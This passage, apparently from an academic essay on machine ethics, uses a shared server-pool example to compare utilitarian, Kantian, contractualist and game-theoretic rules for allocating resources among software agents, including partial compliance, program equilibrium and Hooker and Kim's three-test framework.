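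Whether this matters depends on how much the number of agents varies. If two, three and four agents are equally likely, the fixed limit gives an average total yield of 33.3, compared with 27.3 without a limit and 36 with a limit adjusted to the number of agents. A rule utilitarian should therefore keep the fixed limit if counting the agents and announcing a new limit would reduce the yield by more than 2.7 per round.

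The limit of 6/*n* is still a fixed rule, because an agent only has to divide 6 by the number of agents. But somebody has to keep that count correct and current, and firms can exploit it by registering more agents. If a firm with one of three agents registers a second, *n* rises to 4 and each agent gets 9, so the firm's yield rises from 12 to 18. Under the fixed limit of 2, a second agent raised it only to 16. The total yield no longer falls, but the other two firms drop from 12 to 9 each. Counting firms instead of agents would remove this incentive, as long as the operator can tell which agents belong together.

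Another rule, which doesn't require counting the agents, lets an agent add a unit only if every unit will still be worth at least 6. The agents can tell this from the server's speed. If they arrive one at a time, the total never exceeds 6, however many agents there are. But the first to arrive may take all 6 units and leave the others with nothing.

### Rules made by the users

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for a long time, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

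- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Sanctions are graduated: they start low and rise with the seriousness and frequency of the offence.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
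- Governments respect the users' right to organise themselves.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

Local rule-making helps because users often know things that an outside authority does not. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had quarrelled over the best places for their nets. They drew up a list of fishing sites and began to assign them by lot each September. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that. The fish migrated west until January and then back east, so the rotation gave every boat an equal chance of catching them. Monitoring took little effort, because fishers would notice anyone else at their assigned site. The rule was fixed in that nobody recalculated the catch each morning, but the fishers could change it if the fish moved.

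Graduated sanctions start small because a first offence may be a mistake or an emergency. A small fine reminds the offender that others are watching and keeps them in the community, and heavier penalties deter repeat offences. A server could slow down an agent that exceeds its limit, then suspend it only if it continues.

Ostrom's evidence comes from comparing cases, so it does not prove that any single principle makes a commons last. People in the communities she studied also expected to keep meeting for years. Agents that exist for a few minutes have no such community, although their owners might.

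Rules must also be easy to learn and to see in operation. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect berries, including a poisonous type that reduced their rewards only after a long delay. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry changed an agent's colour, and others could earn a reward by punishing that agent. The agents did better with this taboo than without it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped them learn more quickly and reliably to punish offenders and obey, at least in the middle stages of training, apparently because it gave them more practice. The experiment supplied both the rules and the reward for punishing, so it shows how agents learn to enforce rules rather than how they arrive at good ones.

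### Policies that agents can check

When agents belong to different organisations, no single operator may know all the rules. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) presents a framework for such systems, whose main application is sharing medical data. For example, a patient called Bob may consent to hospitals in the European Union using his X-rays, while data protection law adds further conditions. The rules themselves can reveal private information, so the organisations cannot just publish every rule to every agent. If a policy mentions Pam's consent to the processing of a file of cancer patients, anyone who reads the policy learns something about Pam's health.

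JustAct separates agreements from statements. Agreements are the few rules that everybody has accepted, which Esterhuyse and colleagues expect a committee to write carefully and seldom revise. Statements are the many pieces of policy, such as consent, that individual agents issue on their own and send only to those who need them. To act, an agent must assemble a justification from an agreement and enough statements to prove that the action is permitted. Any observer who receives the justification can check the proof and will reach the same verdict. Esterhuyse and colleagues write policies as simple if–then rules, so an observer can trace every conclusion back through the rules that produced it.

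Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that no later statement or agreement can refute a decision that an action is currently permitted, so an agent can still rely on its proof in an audit a year later. They checked the specification with a proof assistant, wrote a working implementation and used it to reproduce the scenarios of Brane, an existing medical data system.

Quotas would be harder for such a framework to handle than consent. Suppose an operator states that 2 units of the pool are free, and two agents each use that statement to justify drawing 2 units. Each proof could be valid by itself, but the two draws together would exceed what is free. To prevent this, the operator could address each statement to one named agent and never promise the same units twice, but it would then be allocating the pool centrally.

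A rule that every agent can read may still have more than one meaning. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, imagines two factories on a river. The fish die if the factories together release more than 100 grams of a pollutant per day, and the smaller factory can release up to 60. A regulation permits the larger factory to release any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". This could mean any amount that ensures the fish survive, which is at most 40 grams. It could also mean any amount that leaves their survival possible, which is at most 100 grams, since the smaller factory might release nothing.

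With a single agent in a predictable world, the two readings permit the same actions, which may be why the ambiguity is easy to miss. The same problem arises in the pool if a rule permits any draw that keeps the total at or below 6 and the other two agents can draw up to 2 units each. The first reading permits a draw of up to 2 units, because the others might draw 4 between them, while the second permits up to 6, because they might draw nothing.

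Shi also distinguishes strong permission, under which *every* action with a certain effect is permitted, from weak permission, under which *some* permitted action has that effect. If a contract obliges the larger factory to release at least 30 grams, it may not release 20, although that would be safe for the fish. But it can still ensure their survival with a permitted action, such as releasing 35. If the contract requires at least 50, no permitted action ensures their survival. Combining the two distinctions gives four forms of permission, and Shi proves that none of them can be defined in terms of the others. A machine that reasons about permissions therefore needs all four. The time needed to check whether one holds grows in proportion to the size of the model.

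Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful law is close to a weak permission to ensure, because it gives each agent some lawful plan that is certain to work if the other agents obey the law. Shi's sense of ensuring is stricter, since the outcome must follow whatever the other agents are able to do. Under a limit of 2, a draw of 2 ensures a yield of 12 in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense, but it ensures nothing in Shi's sense if the others are able to use up the whole pool.

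### Gaps, loopholes and authorship

Formal languages can remove ambiguity from rules, but they do not fill gaps in them. If a rule limits how many units an agent may draw but not how many it may reserve, an agent could reserve the whole pool and keep the others out without drawing anything. Whoever runs the system has to decide whether agents may take actions that the rules do not cover. If agents may do whatever is not forbidden, they will find uses that the rule writer never considered. If they may do only what the rules allow, as in JustAct, where an agent must first prove that it has permission, gaps in the rules also block harmless actions.

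People who write rules sometimes leave gaps on purpose. Lawyers call a term open-textured if its meaning is left for a judge to settle in a particular dispute, as with "reasonable use" of a server. Requiring reasonable use closes many loopholes, because a firm that splits one agent into ten can hardly call that reasonable. But a main reason for having fixed rules was that agents could work out for themselves exactly what they may do, and under this requirement they no longer can.

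Who writes the rules also affects who benefits. Suppose two firms already use the pool and write the rules before a third arrives. They allow established users 2.5 units each and newcomers 1. The total draw is 6, so nothing goes to waste, and the rule is predictable and easy to apply and audit. The established firms get 15 each and the newcomer gets 6, which is less than the 9 it would have had with no rule. Under rule utilitarianism the newcomer has no ground for complaint, since the yields sum to 36 however the 6 units are divided, but under Ostrom's third principle it does, because it had no part in making a rule that it must follow.

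## What each criterion requires when others do not comply

Partial compliance is the biggest problem for a criterion justified by the claim that everyone does well if everyone follows it, because an agent that follows it alone may do worse than if it had ignored it.

Suppose one agent in the pool keeps to a draw of 2 while the other two maximize their own gain. Each of those two draws half of what the rest leave, or 10/3 units. The total draw is about 8.7, and each unit is worth about 3.3. The agent that held back gets 6.7, and the other two get 11.1 each. If it had also maximized its own gain, each of the three would have got 9.

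| Agents that keep to 2 | Yield to each of them | Yield to each self-interested agent | Sum of yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 | 27 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 12 | – | 36 |

Whatever the other two agents do, an agent gets more by being self-interested than by keeping to the limit: 9 instead of 6.7 if both others are self-interested, 11.1 instead of 8 if one is, and 16 instead of 12 if neither is. But the total yield rises with each agent that keeps to the limit.

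### Coercion by a public authority

Under Kant's principle of right, a violation by others does not change the duties of an agent who complies. The principle permits coercion that removes the violation, but within a state the injured party may not do the coercing. *Kant’s Justification of State Authority and Its Limits* quotes the essay "Theory and Practice", in which Kant reserves rightful coercion for the head of state. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) describes the state's powers as morally required even though private persons lack them.

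An agent whose neighbour overdraws should therefore report it to the operator rather than delete the neighbour's jobs itself. If the operator cuts the neighbour back to 2 units at once, the compliant agents get their 12 again. An operator that relies on fines must set them high enough to make up for the violations it misses. An agent gains 4 by drawing 4 while the others draw 2, so if the operator catches half of all violations, the fine must be more than 8 to deter this.

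Kant asks for much less restraint where no authority exists. He writes at 6:307 that nobody has to respect what another person possesses unless that person gives an equal assurance in return. The agents' main duty is then to set up an authority. Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, argue that Kant has not established this duty, because provisional ownership is logically impossible and property therefore cannot be the source of the duty. If they are right, agents in an unregulated pool do not have even provisional quotas. The objection matters less on a company's own server, where contracts already give the operator authority.

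### Taking the others' conduct as given

An act utilitarian in the pool brings the total draw as close to 6 as it can, whatever the others draw. If the other two draw 3 each, it should draw nothing. They then raise their draws to 4 each, and the yields are 0, 16 and 16. The total yield of 32 is higher than the 28.9 that a steady draw of 2 would have produced, so drawing nothing was the better choice by the act utilitarian's criterion.

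Two act utilitarians who share the pool with one self-interested agent end up drawing nothing. The self-interested agent draws 6 and gets 36, the largest total the pool can yield. Act utilitarianism therefore does very well by its own standard, total welfare, when only some agents follow it, but it gives the whole resource to the agent that does not.

### How much acceptance to assume

To compare the effects of different codes, rule utilitarians have to decide how many people to imagine accepting each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if they imagine everyone accepting a code, its rules about punishment would have almost no use but would still take effort to teach. This has the strange result that the best code would leave those rules out and give no guidance on dealing with violators.

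Brad Hooker evaluates a moral code by assuming that 90% of each new generation accepts it. He chose the figure as a compromise, high enough to keep the idea that moral rules are for everyone and low enough that violations are a real problem. Michael Ridge objects that 90% is arbitrary, since 89% or 91% would do as well, and that a code chosen for 90% acceptance may work badly in a society where only 60% accept it. His variable-rate version selects the code with the highest average expected value across all levels of acceptance, from 0% to 100%.

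We can compare the two in the pool. Suppose each agent accepts a limit with the same probability, teaching costs nothing, and agents that reject the limit do the best they can for themselves. The equal limit with the highest expected total yield is 2 if acceptance is certain. It is about 1.93 at Hooker's 90% and about 1.71 with Ridge's average. The limit falls because those who reject it overuse the pool, and the others can reduce the waste by drawing less. If exactly one agent accepted the limit, the best limit would be 0, as under act utilitarianism.

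It seems unfair to ask more of people who comply because others refuse. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, raise a similar objection about aid to strangers, since they expect Ridge's theory to require enormous sacrifices when hardly anyone else helps, whereas Hooker's rule limits each person's total sacrifice. They also show that one unusual value can distort an average. Suppose code A is worth 100 at acceptance levels of 1%, 50% and 100%, while code B is worth −10, −10 and 323 at those levels. B would be chosen because its average is 101 and A's is 100, even though A is better at two of the three levels.

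Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, describes a version that weights each level of acceptance by its probability. It would select Code B only if full acceptance were fairly likely. The weighted version seems the best choice for a server, because its operator can estimate from past logs how many agents will comply. It is much harder to apply to the moral code of a whole society.

The philosopher Holly Smith points out in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that a code's value also depends on what the people who reject it do instead. For example, if agents that rejected the limit always drew 4, the best limit by Ridge's average would be about 1.43 instead of 1.71. People can reject a code in countless ways, and Smith sees no principled way to choose among them. For an operator with good records, how agents behave when they reject the code is an empirical question, though not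 an easy one.

Hooker and Fletcher add an exception to discourage free riding: nobody owes "self-denying restraint towards others who refuse to do the same for you". This protects compliant agents but makes the rule depend on what others do, which leads to Smith's other objection. Smith imagines three factories on a river that becomes polluted if two or more of them discharge waste into it. Each factory follows a code under which it burns its waste, at some cost, only if exactly one of the others is discharging. Otherwise it discharges, because burning would either fail to save the river or be unnecessary. All three obey the code if they all discharge and pollute the river, but they also all obey it if one discharges and two burn, which keeps the river healthy, so universal acceptance of the code has no definite value.

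The pool has the same problem under the rule "draw 2 if the other two do, and otherwise do the best you can for yourself". Three agents can obey it by drawing 2 each, for a total yield of 36, or by drawing 3 each, for a total of 27. Smith considers the objection fatal to rule utilitarianism. That seems too strong, since a rule can also specify how to begin. If the agents interact repeatedly and all obey the rule "draw 2 at first, and continue as long as the others do", the only possible result is that each draws 2 every time.

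### Kantian agents among self-interested ones

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* reports that the philosopher Jon Elster accuses Kantian optimisers of "magical thinking" because they act as if their own choices could determine what others do. An agent that draws 2 beside two self-interested agents need not believe that the others will copy it, even if it appears to. It may instead treat the best common action as a standard of conduct, and the objection is then that following this standard leaves the agent worse off.

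Roemer's multiplicative test can leave an agent that applies it even worse off. In *Moral Geometry*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) consider two firms with payoffs of the same form as in the pool, one self-interested and one Kantian, which applies the multiplicative test. The only possible outcome is that the Kantian firm produces nothing. The same happens in the pool with one Kantian and two self-interested agents. The self-interested agents keep the total draw at 8 or more, so the Kantian would prefer everyone to scale down whenever it draws anything.

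In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, Sloev and Lianos show that a Kantian agent can escape exploitation without giving up the test. In their model, agents meet in pairs and contribute to a public good. Each agent benefits in proportion to the total contribution and pays a cost that rises ever faster with its own. For a numerical example, let agent 1's payoff be

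4(x₁ + x₂) − 2x₁²,

and let agent 2's payoff have the same form.

A self-interested agent increases its contribution x until contributing more would no longer raise its payoff. This happens at 4x = 4, so it contributes 1 whatever its partner does. Two self-interested agents get 8 − 2 = 6 each. Two Kantians each contribute 2, the best amount if both contribute the same, and get 16 − 8 = 8 each.

Suppose a Kantian agent contributes x and a self-interested agent contributes 1. If both contributions were scaled by r, the Kantian's payoff would be 4r(x + 1) − 2r²x². For r = 1 to maximize this payoff, x² must equal x + 1, so x is about 1.62. The self-interested agent then gets about 8.47, while the Kantian gets about 5.24, which is less than it would have got by contributing 1.

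Sloev and Lianos then let Kantians scale only the part of a contribution above the self-interested level of 1. A self-interested partner contributes nothing above that level, so scaling changes only the Kantian's own contribution. Since the Kantian gains nothing by exceeding 1 alone, it contributes 1 and each agent gets 6. Two Kantians can still contribute an extra unit each, which gives each of them 8.

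| Agent | Payoff with a Kantian partner | Payoff with a self-interested partner |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian, scaling from 0 | 8 | 5.24 |
| Self-interested, when Kantians scale from 0 | 8.47 | 6 |
| Kantian, scaling from 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Self-interested, when Kantians scale from 1 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose agents meet at random and the more successful type spreads. When Kantians scale from 0, self-interested agents do better with either kind of partner, so the Kantians die out. When Kantians scale from 1 and make up a share k of the population, they get an average payoff of 6 + 2k, while self-interested agents get 6. The Kantian type is then evolutionarily stable and the self-interested type is not. A type is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers of the other type do worse when nearly everyone belongs to it.

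The result depends on several assumptions. Agents must be able to recognise one another's type. Two Kantians that contribute nothing extra also pass the test, but Sloev and Lianos assume that they settle on the better outcome. The result also assumes that a self-interested agent's best contribution never depends on what its partner does.

This last assumption fails in the pool, where self-interested agents draw more when others hold back. The idea still works if agents measure restraint from the Nash draw of 3 and count any draw above 3 as negative restraint. Three Kantians can then hold back one unit each, drawing 2, and get 12 each. If even one of the three is self-interested, the only outcome that passes is no restraint, and all three get 9. The two Kantians do better this way than if they kept to 2, which would get them only 8 each.

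### When partly Kantian agents survive

In their 2013 article on *homo moralis*, a partly Kantian agent, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull assume that agents cannot see one another's type. Whether such an agent survives then depends on s, the probability that a rare newcomer meets another of its own type instead of a member of the established population. This probability is 0 under random matching and higher if agents tend to meet relatives, neighbours or copies of themselves.

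When only two agents share a pool of 12, self-interested agents each draw 4 and get 4 × 4 = 16. Suppose a few newcomers draw 3.5 instead. A newcomer gets 3.5 × 4.5 = 15.75 when it meets an established agent and 3.5 × 5 = 17.5 when it meets another newcomer. If s is 0, newcomers average 15.75 and disappear. If s is ½, they average about 16.6 and spread.

In general, when the established agents draw y, a newcomer that draws x averages

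(1 − s) × x(12 − x − y) + s × x(12 − 2x).

This is what *homo moralis* maximises in this pool if its Kantian weight k equals s. When the established agents have that weight, a newcomer cannot earn more by drawing a different amount. Alger and Weibull proved that, under certain conditions, selection favours this degree of morality and types that behave differently are unstable. Random matching therefore favours pure self-interest, and only agents that always meet their own kind should become fully Kantian.

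### Programs that read one another

Software agents can sometimes inspect one another's code before they act. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) considers games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by changing only their own program.

In the pool, an agent could submit the program "if the other two programs are identical to this one, draw 2; otherwise draw 3". If all three submit it, each gets 12. If one agent submits anything else, the other two draw 3 each and that agent can get at most 9. Cooperation is therefore in every agent's interest even when there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

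Program equilibrium doesn't guarantee fairness. Three programs could assign draws of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, and switch to drawing 6 each if any program differs from the agreed text. An agent assigned 0.5 that submitted a different program would get nothing instead of 3, so this division is also an equilibrium.

Comparing text is also fragile, since an extra space ends cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. But rival firms may refuse to show their code, or show one program and run another. An operator that runs all the programs itself could prevent the substitution.

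### Is "cooperate if others do" a tailored maxim?

A universal-law test has to exclude tailored maxims such as John Doe's, from which he profits because borrowers with other names keep their promises. "Draw 2 if the others do" also contains a convenient condition, but between two agents it never lets one profit from restraint that it refuses to share. It also fits Kant's requirement that obligations be reciprocal. It therefore looks like a legitimate refinement, although the test would also permit three agents to keep drawing 3 because each is waiting for the others to draw 2.

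The scales in *Moral Geometry* are much closer to tailoring. There, a Kantian agent publicly chooses how to measure actions before the game begins, and must use the same measure for both agents. In games like the pool, a suitable choice brings its payoff as close as it likes to the Nash payoff. Suppose two agents share a pool of 12, and the Kantian wants to draw 3.9 while the other draws 4.05. The Kantian then gets about 15.8, almost the Nash payoff of 16. For its draw to pass the test, it needs a scale on which raising both agents' measured actions by the same percentage changes its own draw by 27 times the percentage it changes the other's. The scale is formally universal, but the only reason to choose it is to make the test agree with self-interest. Measuring restraint from the Nash draw is easier to defend, since every agent would draw that amount without cooperation.

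With more than two agents, giving up restraint can harm those who still comply. Suppose one agent in the pool always draws 2, another is self-interested and a third follows the conditional policy. If the third also draws 2, the two restrained agents get 8 each. If it pursues its own interest in response to the violator, it gets 11.1, and the agent that always draws 2 gets only 6.7. Hooker's exception lets agents drop restraint only towards those who refuse it, but an extra draw from a shared pool hurts everyone else who uses it. An operator that slows down only the violator avoids this problem.

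The policy also needs a threshold. With ten agents, the best common draw is 0.6, which gives each agent 3.6, compared with about 1.2 if nobody holds back. If one agent is self-interested, the other nine still get about 2 each by keeping to 0.6, and if two are, the other eight get 1.44. With three violators, the compliant agents get slightly less than they would if nobody held back. Under the maxim "cooperate if everyone else does", a single violator would end an arrangement that still benefits all ten. "Cooperate if at least seven others do" would preserve it, and every agent could adopt the same threshold.

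## Where the criteria agree, conflict and have been combined

When the three agents in the pool are identical, criteria from all three families select draws of 2 each: the simple Kantian equilibrium, the largest product of yields, the largest minimum and the best equal limit. The criteria no longer all select the same draws once agent 1 values its yield twice as much as the others value theirs. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the theories behind them nevertheless support the same principles. He described Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

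### Parfit's argument for convergence

Parfit first changes Kant's test by dropping maxims. A rare maxim such as John Doe's can pass when it should fail. Conversely, an egoist who pays his debts only because it benefits him acts on a maxim that fails, although paying them is not wrong. Parfit's test therefore applies to principles that everyone would accept. His argument has six premises:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
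2. People could rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will.
3. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
4. Everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to will the acceptance of those principles.
5. Nobody's impartial reasons for them are decisively outweighed by other reasons, such as personal ones.
6. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone would have sufficient reason to will.

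The argument implies that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best, as rule consequentialists claim. It does not support act utilitarianism.

A person has sufficient reason for a choice if no stronger reasons count against it, so someone can have sufficient reason for either of two options. The "best" outcome here is the one that everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. Premise 4 is therefore close to a definition, and most of the dispute is about premises 5 and 6.

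In an example of Parfit's, one person is stranded on a rock and five on another, and a lifeboat can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. The one person is nearer the lifeboat, so he has strong personal reasons to want a principle of saving whoever is nearest. Parfit thinks this person would also have sufficient reason to accept a principle of saving the larger number, because five people would live. The five do not have sufficient reason to accept the principle of saving the nearest, since their personal and impartial reasons both count against it. So the principle of saving the larger number is the only one that all six could rationally will.

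### The agents that get nothing

Premise 5 is harder to accept in the pool example. Payoffs of 72, 0 and 0 give the largest sum with agent 1's higher values. Compared with equal draws, agent 1 gains 48 and the other two lose 12 each. If "best" means the largest sum, premise 5 implies that the owners of agents 2 and 3 have sufficient reason to accept a principle that leaves them with nothing.

That is plausible if the payoffs are minutes saved on unimportant jobs, but much less so if the owners live on what their agents earn. In the rescue, the best principle prevents five deaths but results in one, whereas in the pool it takes everything from two owners to benefit a third who would have had the most anyway.

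A defender of Parfit can repeat the utilitarian reply that urgent jobs may move from agent to agent, but this does not help owners whose jobs are never urgent. A better reply is that the largest sum need not be best. Parfit took seriously the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and on that view an outcome of 72, 0 and 0 may not be best. This reply preserves premise 5, but the argument then leads to a welfare criterion that already includes fairness, and no longer shows that a universal-law test agrees with maximising the sum.

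The argument also requires people to have reasons to care about outcomes impartially, whatever they want. If owners had only self-interested reasons, each would want a principle that gave it the whole pool, and no principle would pass. When agents differ, Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium usually fails to exist for the same reason.

### Scanlon, Wolf and Otsuka

In *How I Am Not a Kantian*, published in the second volume of *On What Matters*, Scanlon replied by distinguishing what people could rationally will from what they could reasonably reject. Perhaps the owner of agent 2 could rationally accept getting nothing for the sake of a larger total, just as someone can rationally give up their life for strangers. It doesn't follow that refusing would be unreasonable. Parfit answered that if there is only one principle that everyone could rationally will, someone must have stronger objections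 to each alternative than anyone has to that principle, so nobody could reasonably reject it. He also urged Scanlon to let objections appeal to impartial reasons and to the combined claims of several people. That change makes agreement much easier to reach, but it removes the best protection Scanlon's theory gives agents 2 and 3, since each could otherwise object on its own behalf.

Susan Wolf's *Hiking the Range*, in the same volume, questions the aim of unifying the theories. She thinks the traditions express different values, which can conflict, and that morality might have no single supreme principle. For example, people could rationally want a principle that protected them from being sacrificed for others, even if more people would die as a result of its acceptance. Parfit replied that if everyone had such strong reasons to want this protection, its acceptance might make things go best.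 This is consistent with his definition. But then one cannot first work out which principles are best and afterwards check whether Kantians agree, because what people have reason to want partly determines what is best.

Michael Otsuka, in *The Kantian Argument for Consequentialism* (2009), disputes whether Parfit succeeds in deriving consequentialism from a Kantian test. One loose point in the derivation is the word "significantly" in premise 6. Draws of 5, 0.5 and 0.5 give payoffs of 60, 3 and 3, for a total of 66 instead of 72. If that is only slightly worse, the premise allows that everyone could also will the principle that produces it. Parfit can say that such principles hardly differ from the best ones, but for the owners of agents 2 and 3 the difference is between getting 3 each and getting nothing.

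### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even a very weak form of individual liberty can conflict with efficiency. He considered methods for ranking outcomes for a group and imposed three conditions:

- The method works whatever preferences the members have.
- If every member prefers one outcome to another, the method ranks it higher.
- At least two members each have a personal sphere, which means that for at least one pair of outcomes, that member's preference alone determines the ranking.

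No method can satisfy all three without sometimes ranking outcomes in a circle. Sen's example has a prude, another man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it.

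| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Other man reads it |
| Other man | Prude reads it | Other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his own business, so "nobody" ranks above "prude". The other man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so "other man" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "prude" to "other man", so "prude" ranks above "other man". Each outcome therefore ranks below another.

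The pool produces a similar circle without anybody caring about someone else's reading. Suppose that each agent's own draw is its personal sphere.

1. Agent 1 prefers draws of 3, 3 and 3 to draws of 2, 3 and 3, because it gets 9 instead of 8.
2. Agent 2 prefers draws of 2, 3 and 3 to draws of 2, 2 and 3, because it gets 12 instead of 10.
3. Agent 3 prefers draws of 2, 2 and 3 to draws of 2, 2 and 2, because it gets 15 instead of 12.
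4. All three agents prefer draws of 2, 2 and 2 to draws of 3, 3 and 3, because each gets 12 instead of 9.

A quota of 2 breaks this circle because no agent then has a right to draw 3. Quotas would not help the two readers, whose conflict arises from their preferences about what the other does.

### Trading rights

One solution is to let people trade their rights. In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive a right when exercising it would leave them worse off in the end. The prude could promise to read the book if the other man promised not to, and both would prefer this to the other man reading it. The three agents sharing the pool could sign a contract to draw 2 each that takes effect only if all of them sign.

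Sen doubted that such contracts solve the problem. The prude has a reason to pretend to have read the book. Enforcing the contract would require someone to watch him at home, which is the sort of intrusion that a personal sphere should prevent. People who value liberty may also refuse to bargain over what someone else reads, even though they have a preference about it.

Enforcement is easier in the pool, where an operator can log each draw without learning anything private. But the agents would still have to agree on a division. Any division of 6 units that gives each agent more than 1.5 is better for all of them than the equilibrium, so a contract might assign draws of 1.6, 1.6 and 2.8. A hard bargainer could get the largest draw, and trade provides no standard for objecting to that.

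Robert Nozick argued instead, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that rights should not help to rank outcomes at all. People exclude some outcomes by exercising their rights, and a group may then choose among those that remain. This avoids the circle, but the result may be inefficient. In Sen's example, the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it, although both would have preferred that the prude read it rather than the other man.

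### Three tests for one action

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply a similar order to machines. They treat generalization, respect for autonomy and utility as separate necessary conditions for ethical action. All three are needed because an action can meet one and fail another. They mention Parfit as a model for drawing on several traditions, but their scheme doesn't depend on his argument.

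Hooker and Kim had earlier explained why they did not give each value a weight and add them up. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain 1, the harm to her autonomy must count for at least 10,001 to outweigh their gains. With one shareholder, 2 is enough. The harm to the manager is the same in both cases, so they treat her autonomy as a limit on the company's options instead of weighing it against the gains.

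An action plan passes the generalization test, described earlier, if the agent's reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons did the same. The autonomy test compares the agent's action plan with other agents' plans. Two plans are consistent if the agent can rationally believe either that both actions can happen together or that the reasons for them can never apply at the same time. For example, if you plan to cross a street only if no cars are coming, I don't interfere with your plan by pulling you back when a car is coming.

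The utility test ranks only the actions that pass the other two. Write u(A) for the total expected utility of action A, and E(A′) for "A′ is available and passes the other two tests". Leaving out the circumstances, A passes only if

◇∀A′( E(A′) → u(A) ≥ u(A′) ).

This test requires that the agent can rationally believe action A would produce at least as much utility as any available action that passes the other tests. Kim and colleagues add up utility for simplicity, but note that one could instead maximise the minimum utility or combine the two aims.

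Each test produces a test proposition, a claim that must be true if the action is ethical. Observation then shows whether it is true. For example, some drivers enter a busy road without waiting for a gap. This may do no harm where other drivers expect it and make room, but it could cause a crash where they don't. A survey of drivers can therefore help determine whether a self-driving car should wait.

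The survey provides facts about what people will do, but it doesn't establish what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) illustrates the danger of ignoring this difference through the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead.

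### A patient who refuses medication

Hooker and Kim apply all three tests to one example. A care system reminds a patient to take medication that would make them a little more comfortable. The patient refuses, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor.

They assume that both options pass the generalization test because they see no clear reason why either would fail. This is reasonable, since supervisors would still learn about missed doses if every care system reported them.

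Notification also passes the autonomy test in the original case. The patient may not want the supervisor to know, but a wish is not a plan of action, and notification does not stop the patient from doing anything. Hooker and Kim then consider a harder case, in which patients lose certain privileges after a reported refusal. Notification now interferes with a patient who plans to use those privileges, unless the patient gave informed consent to the policy on entering the institution. A patient who consented cannot coherently plan to use the privileges without taking the medication. The system reports only missed doses, so its reasons for notifying and the patient's reasons for using the privileges can never apply together.

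The utility test then compares the remaining options. Hooker and Kim assume that notification produces more utility because the medication makes the patient more comfortable, so the system should notify. In the harder case, notification without the patient's consent fails the autonomy test, so its utility no longer matters.

They do not repeat the utility comparison after adding the loss of privileges, although the comparison should count that loss as a harm to the patient. If the loss outweighs the small gain in comfort, the system should stay silent even if the patient has consented.

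### Scarce goods and coercion

The autonomy test works less well when agents want the same thing. McDonald imagines two guests at a party who both plan to eat the last slice of brie. Whichever guest takes it first makes the other's plan impossible but has done nothing wrong. The same problem arises when two agents each plan to draw 7 units from a pool of 12.

Kim and colleagues protect only ethical plans, which they define recursively. A plan is unethical if it violates one of the other two principles or interferes with an ethical plan. Two conflicting draws on a shared resource may both pass the other tests. If both are then treated as ethical, each interferes with an ethical plan, so both become unethical. But interfering with an unethical plan is permitted, so both become ethical again. The definition can be applied consistently only if one plan is ethical and the other is not, and it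 doesn't determine which. Like Wright's program for conflicting laws, it needs an outside decision, such as first come, first served.

Hooker and Kim also forbid a plan that conflicts with a set of other plans that could all be carried out together, even if it is compatible with each of them separately. For example, if one agent plans to draw 9 units and two others plan to draw 2 each, the draw of 9 is compatible with either of the other plans but not with both. Like joint performance, this principle permits three draws of 4, so the utility test is still needed to prevent waste.

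*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) argues that stopping unethical behaviour does not violate autonomy if it stops nothing else. For example, if a household robot wrecks the furniture between chores, its owner can install a fix that stops only the wrecking. An operator could likewise cut an agent back to its quota, as under Kant's argument for coercion. Suspending the agent's account would also stop its legitimate jobs. Hooker allows this extra interference only if other ethical principles permit it and the agent implicitly consents, by being committed to doing the same to others in the same circumstances.

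### When no action passes

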